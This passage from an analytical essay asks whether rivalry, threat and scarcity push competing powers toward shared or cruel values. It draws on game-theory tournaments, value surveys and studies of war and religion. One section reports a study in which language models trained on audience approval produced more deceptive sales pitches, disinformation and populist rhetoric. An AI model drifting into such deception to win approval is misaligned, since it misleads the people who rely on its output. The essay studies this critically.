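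Mistakes are a serious problem for Tit for Tat. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Generous strategies do better when there are errors because they sometimes let a defection pass, which ends the cycle. States that misread each other's intentions could get stuck in the same kind of cycle.

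Tit for Tat's success also depends on how success is measured. It can never outscore the opponent it is playing. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that Tit for Tat comes last in the first tournament if the programs are ranked by how many opponents they beat rather than by total points. Total points are the right measure for a power that wants to be rich, but the number of opponents beaten may be a better one for a power that wants to dominate its neighbours.

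Niceness, meaning never defecting first, is more robust than Tit for Tat. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs in the first tournament, including one that played at random, into three groups of five in every possible way and held a final between the group winners. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these tournaments, but nice programs won 99.7%. These tournaments still ranked programs by points rather than victories, though.

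The tournaments also provide a small test of vengefulness, which seemed the most likely route from selection to cruel final values. Tit for Tat punishes a defection once and then forgives. Another program, Friedman, cooperated until its opponent defected and then defected for the rest of the match. It averaged 473 points in the first tournament, compared with 504 for Tit for Tat, and came seventh of the eight nice programs. Punishing defections was beneficial, but punishing them endlessly was less so because it ruined the chance of cooperating later.

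### Helping your own colour

Tit for Tat treats everybody alike, but in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated creatures that could see which group others belonged to. The creatures live on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each has one of four colours and two rules, one for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and one for whether to help neighbours of other colours.

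Each creature starts every turn with a 12% chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. Offspring appear in an empty square next to their parent and usually inherit its colour and rules. Every creature has a 10% chance of dying each turn.

After 2,000 turns, about 75% of the creatures helped only their own colour. About 15% helped everyone, 8% helped nobody, and 2% helped only other colours.

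Helpful creatures do well in clusters. One with four helpful neighbours of its own colour has a 20% chance of reproducing, compared with 12% for a selfish creature among other selfish ones. Helping everyone and helping only one's own colour lead to different results where clusters of different colours meet. Suppose two creatures of different colours live side by side, each with three helpful neighbours of its own colour. One helps everyone and the other helps only its own colour. The first has a 17% chance of reproducing and the second 21%, because the first helps the second but gets no help in return.

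Creatures that help everyone do nearly as well as those that favour their own colour while the grid still has plenty of empty space, but they lose ground when it fills up and clusters collide. In later runs without creatures that favoured their own colour, those that helped everyone made up about 84% of the population.

The result also requires creatures to stay close to where they were born. *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism* argues that most neighbours are therefore clones, and colour is just a rough way to recognise relatives. Creatures with a better way to recognise relatives outcompete those that favour everyone of their own colour. On this view, the simulation mostly reproduces what biologists already knew about helping kin and is little evidence about ethnocentrism. That criticism seems fair, since most citizens of a modern state are not closely related.

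The outcome still shows how rival groups can come to have correlated values. All four colours end up dominated by the same rule, although each colour helps different creatures by following it. Dividing the grid among more colours would not average the rule away. But the rule is only to withhold help. Creatures in this world cannot attack each other, so cruelty could not have evolved even if it would have been useful.

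### Language models that compete for customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition among AI systems that write for an audience. ("Moloch" is a nickname, from an essay by Scott Alexander, for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.) They had two fairly small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

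For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Another AI system played 20 members of the audience, who gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and the reasoning behind it. In the more successful of their two methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. A third AI system checked the messages written before and after training for deception and other problems.

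The table gives the results for this method. The gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against the untrained version exceeds 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in share of wins | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
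| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of dead from 78 to 80.

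El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which look more dramatic than the absolute rates in their table. For example, the 14% rise in Llama's deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is more worrying, because false posts went from one in 60 to one in 21.

El and Zou also tested whether real people would respond like the simulated ones by showing them pairs of product descriptions. Descriptions by the trained Llama won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the gain in sales, but not the rise in deception on other tasks, which depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Only misleading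 sales claims and populist rhetoric rose for both models, with both training methods and both audiences.

The experiment also doesn't isolate competition. The two messages that competed during training came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted its model to please customers would train it in much the same way. El and Zou did not compare their models with ones that had learned to please an audience without a rival. The danger they found may come from optimising for approval, which competition gives companies a strong reason to do.

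If rivals all train their models on the same audience, the audience could be a common cause of the models' behaviour. On social media, Qwen began with far fewer false posts than Llama and ended with nearly as many, so the gap between them shrank from 6.1 percentage points to 0.7. This is consistent with the audience pushing both models towards the same behaviour, but they clearly converged on only one of the five measures, and they moved further apart on populism.

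The distinction between conduct and values is harder to draw for these models than for people. Someone who cheats in an online experiment can be honest an hour later, but the change that training makes to a model lasts until someone retrains it. El and Zou tested their models only on the tasks they had trained them for, so it is unclear whether the dishonesty would spread to other tasks. It might, because Betley and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples also behaved harmfully in unrelated situations.

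Populist rhetoric comes closest to the hostility that could make people want their enemies to suffer. Before training, the model's statement for one candidate called him a defender of the Constitution, and after training it accused the "radical progressive left" of assaulting the Constitution. Nobody told the model to name an enemy, but the simulated voters preferred statements that did. Opposing candidates who trained their models on the preferences of such voters could end up equally hostile while blaming each other.

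## Surveys of values under threat and scarcity

Researchers can ask living people about their values, whereas historians have to infer what people wanted from what they did. Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used 40 of these questions to test whether countries' values are becoming more alike. Their data run to 2022 and cover 406,185 people in 76 countries.

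They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, took the average for each country, and measured how far apart the averages were. Countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation between countries rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

At first, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By their latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. Usually, only the rich Western countries changed, becoming more tolerant while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same.

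The divergence has slowed. Among 33 countries with data for all three decades, values grew further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s.

The values of neighbouring countries have meanwhile grown more alike. The link between how close two countries are and how similar their values are rose from 0.13 in the survey's third round to 0.35 in its seventh, where 0 means no relationship. Similar incomes were a stronger predictor, at 0.59 in the latest round.

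Regional blocs limit how much protection the divergence can give. Suppose 50 countries form five regions of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between countries in the same region and 0.2 between countries in different regions. They are equivalent to 4.3 independent countries. If the correlation within regions rises to 0.6 and the correlation between regions falls to 0.1, that number rises only to 4.8, because the countries within each region have become more alike even as the regions have drifted apart.

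### What the spread of values can't reveal

A wide spread between countries doesn't rule out a common cause like the harsh turn in the ten-power example. If each country's score has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the expected variance between countries at one moment is σ²(1 − ρ). The shared part of the variance drops out. If a depression raised vengefulness by the same amount in all 76 countries, for example, the gaps between them would not change, so this measure would not detect it.

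The period also had no war between great powers, and Jackson and Medvedev accept that their results may be specific to the years after decolonisation and around the end of the Cold War. The seven questions with the largest divergence concern sex, marriage, death and obedience, and none concerns cruelty.

Still, this evidence counts against the view that contact and competition make societies want the same things. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that competition may have made values diverge, as Western countries embraced individual freedom more firmly as part of their identity and other countries reaffirmed their own traditions. They mention that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values. If they are right, rivalry can make societies' values less correlated, though their data don't test this explanation.

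They also found that countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians broadly agree on tolerating divorce and abortion, while Ghanaians and Chinese agree on different values. South Africa and India are more divided internally and closer to the world average. Diversified banks face a similar trade-off, since variety within each bank makes the banks more alike.

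### Threat and strict norms

Pressure might push countries in the same direction even if they have drifted apart in calmer times. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand and her colleagues (2011) asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how strict their country's social norms were and how strongly others would disapprove of someone who broke them. They call nations with strong norms and little tolerance of deviance "tight" and the others "loose". Pakistan was the tightest, scoring 12.3, and Ukraine the loosest, scoring 1.6.

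The researchers compared these scores with records of each nation's institutions and the dangers it had faced. The correlations in the table control for national wealth.

| Feature of the nation | Correlation with strict norms |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Natural disasters | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Autocratic government | 0.47 |
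| Keeping the death penalty | 0.60 |
| Murder rate | −0.45 |

Threats from neighbours most closely resemble the rivalry between competing powers. Their correlation of 0.41 with strictness means that they account for about 17% of its variation. With so few nations, the true correlation could be close to zero or above 0.6.

If the link is causal and ten powers all face the same unpredictable level of threat, their strictness would have a correlation of about 0.17, and the ten would count as about four independent powers. But rivals seldom face equal threats, and unequal threats would make them less alike. Britain and Austria, for example, did not face equal threats after the Napoleonic Wars.

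The study can't establish that threats cause strict norms. Gelfand thinks the influence probably runs both ways, and a strict, autocratic state might provoke its neighbours. The study surveyed only about 200 people in each nation, often from a single city, and about half of all participants were students.

A society can also have strict norms without being cruel. Norway scored 9.5, above Turkey and China, and it has some of the most humane prisons in the world. The Hutterites, whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto counted among the tightest societies he studied, are pacifists. The link with the death penalty is more worrying because it suggests that tight nations punish more harshly, but their lower murder rates suggest that their people also suffer less violence from each other.

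### When people feel poor

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue more broadly in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) that people who grow up unsure of having enough to live on give priority to order and economic security, and tend to distrust outsiders. People who take survival for granted care more about freedom, tolerance and self-expression. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes their map of countries, which has one axis for this difference, from "survival" to "self-expression" values, and another from traditional to secular values.

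Their theory predicts that survival values would return everywhere if Malthusian competition pushed everyone back to subsistence. Something like this may have happened on a small scale in the 1990s. Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000) and found that Russia and several other former communist countries moved towards survival values as their economies collapsed. A common cause would make several countries shift together like this after the same shock. But these countries had also lost their governments and official ideology, so poverty may not have been the only reason.

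Growing richer has not had the same effect on values everywhere. Jackson and Medvedev found that wealthier European countries had more distinctive values, but found no clear relationship in Asia or Africa. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, which widened the gap between them by half.

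Growing poorer might affect countries just as unevenly. Even if it affected them all alike, someone with survival values wants to be safe and may not care much who is harmed in the process, which is closer to indifference than to cruelty.

Scarcity may also encourage zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva studied it among 20,400 Americans in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023). People thought in more zero-sum terms if their families had risen less from one generation to the next, or if their ancestors had been enslaved. These are correlations across generations, so other things that parents pass to their children could explain them.

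Americans who held a zero-sum view of the world were more likely to want strict limits on immigration, but also more likely to support redistribution to the poor and affirmative action, so they did not share one political programme. Two powers in a harsh rivalry could both come to believe that every gain is someone else's loss and still disagree completely about who should gain.

### After a war

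Researchers have sometimes been able to study war's effects on values in conditions close to an experiment. In northern Uganda, the Lord's Resistance Army abducted young people more or less indiscriminately, so the abducted were otherwise similar to those who escaped abduction. Christopher Blattman compared the two groups in *From Violence to Voting* (2009) and found that abduction made people substantially more likely to vote and to become community leaders. The violence they had witnessed seemed to explain most of the difference.

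Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies of this kind, with data from more than 40 countries, in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). People who had suffered more from war tended to cooperate more with those around them, for example by joining local groups or sharing more in experimental games. Not all the studies had a comparison as good as Blattman's, but many compared people from the same area who had experienced different amounts of violence. Similar results from so many places are hard to explain by chance.

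Some of this kindness may extend only to one's own group. Bauer and colleagues ran simple sharing games in Georgia and Sierra Leone for *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases* (2014). People whom war had affected between the ages of about 7 and 20 shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. This change in what people want apparently lasts. Two countries at war could both end up with citizens who are more loyal but care no more than before about the other side. War would have made the two populations alike in their loyalty, which a cruel government could exploit as easily as a decent one.

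Threat can also change how people vote. In *Terrorism and Voting*, Anna Getmansky and Thomas Zeitzoff (2014) studied Israeli towns as rockets from Gaza gained range. They estimate that coming within range raised right-wing parties' share of a town's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. Since the rockets' range depended mainly on technology, this is good evidence that the threat caused the change. The voters may have wanted protection more than revenge. In the British poll of 1941, people in bombed areas were less keen on reprisals, which is a reason not to assume that threatened voters want revenge.

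### Vengeful gods

Research on religion comes closest to showing that pressure makes people want others to suffer. Jackson, Caluori and colleagues (2021) propose in *Tight Cultures and Vengeful Gods* that threats make people favour strict norms, which make them keener to punish anyone who breaks them. Since nobody can catch every offender, people are then drawn to belief in a god who will.

Belief in hell ranges from 34% of people in Seattle to 65% in Houston. Jackson and colleagues rated 48 US states for dangers such as tornadoes, disease, hunger and infant mortality. People in the more dangerous states were more likely to believe in hell, after allowing for how religious they were. When the researchers also accounted for how strict each state was, the estimated effect of danger fell by about half, from 0.17 to 0.08. This fits their explanation that danger makes societies stricter, which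 in turn encourages belief in hell. But states differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish cause.

They therefore also ran experiments. In one, American Christians imagined their country in the year 3000. One group read that it suffered from disasters, disease and shortages, and the other that it was safe and well supplied. The first group expressed more belief in a punishing God. But the researchers had dropped 219 of the 663 initial participants for failing checks on the scenario. If one scenario was easier to misread than the other, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

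In another experiment, people imagined belonging to a society with either strict or relaxed norms. Those who imagined strict norms rated God about two standard deviations more punitive. The difference is probably this large partly because people were answering as members of the imagined society, and could easily guess that a strict society would have a strict God. The experiment also had no neutral group, so relaxed norms may have made God seem less punitive, rather than strict norms making God seem more so.

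The wish to punish and the belief in a punishing God may strengthen each other, since the data fit equally well with the belief coming first. It isn't clear that either would make a power more dangerous, because someone who trusts God to punish the wicked may see less need to do it himself.

### Who would create hell

The survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is more alarming because it asked whether people should create hell themselves. Althaus and co-authors surveyed 3,082 people in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met a few other conditions. The statement about creating hell was one of three in favour of eternal punishment. Agreement with a statement counted only if the respondent also chose "forever" and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain.

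| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The combined measure matters because agreement with single questions was much higher and people's answers were often inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Some people may have wanted hell only as a deterrent. Others may have skimmed the question and answered as if it asked whether they disapproved of evil people.

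Random clicking would not produce these results. Someone who picked randomly from the 7 levels of agreement, 11 lengths of time and 101 percentages would meet all three conditions about 4% of the time. Always choosing the highest answer wouldn't produce them either, because the survey also asked what share of humanity deserved an extremely happy life, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two shares added up to more than 110%.

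The differences between countries are much less certain than the existence of such people. An average of about 180 respondents per country remained, so a figure of 12% could easily be off by five points by chance. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, and those who did still gave inconsistent answers. One company recruited the American and British respondents and another recruited the rest, which may explain part of the gap. Among Americans, 39% of the first company's respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of the second's. The lower figure is closer to the one in representative surveys. Professional translators prepared the questions, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may still have different meanings in different languages.

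Strict norms don't explain the pattern well. Pakistan had the strictest norms of the 33 nations in Gelfand's survey but is in the lower group here. Religion can't be the whole explanation either, because most people in China and Britain are not religious. Within the sample, wanting to create hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with fanatical attitudes (up to 0.37), such as thinking that society should always follow one's own principles whether or not others agree.

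A sizeable minority in every country gave these answers, although the six have very different governments, religions and enemies. This suggests that the wish comes from something that human societies share, perhaps the common feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, which a few people take to an extreme. No arms race between states is needed to create it. (All six countries do have rivals, so the survey can't show whether the wish would be rarer in a world without them.)

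### From citizens to rulers

If every country contains such people, a cruel ruler could come to power in any of them. That alone doesn't make the powers' values correlated. But their values would be correlated if the path to power helps or hinders such people to much the same degree everywhere, and we are uncertain what that degree is.

Suppose that 12% of people would create eternal torment if they could. If they are twice as likely as others to reach the top, about 21% of rulers would be such people. If they are half as likely, about 6% would be. If both possibilities are equally likely and whichever is true applies to every power, the correlation between powers is only about 0.05, and ten powers provide about as much diversification as seven independent ones. The shared source therefore does little to weaken diversification against a cruel majority, but it makes it likely that at least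 one power will have a cruel ruler. Even if the chance is only 6% for each power, the chance that at least one of ten has a cruel ruler is nearly a half.

Nobody has given this survey to heads of government, and rulers can be gentler or harsher than their people. Britain's parliament abolished hanging for murder in the 1960s, although most of the public wanted to keep it. Several rulers responsible for atrocities had a hatred of their enemies that few of their subjects can have shared. Althaus and co-authors also worry that a sufficiently powerful AI could make building a hell almost as easy as answering a question about one.

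Today's attitudes are an even weaker guide to powers that may exist centuries from now. In the sixteenth century, people in much of Europe gathered to watch heretics burn alive, and many of them presumably thought the heretics deserved worse. Most of those countries no longer execute anyone. Someone surveying attitudes in 1550 could hardly have predicted that change, and someone surveying them today can predict no better whether it will last.
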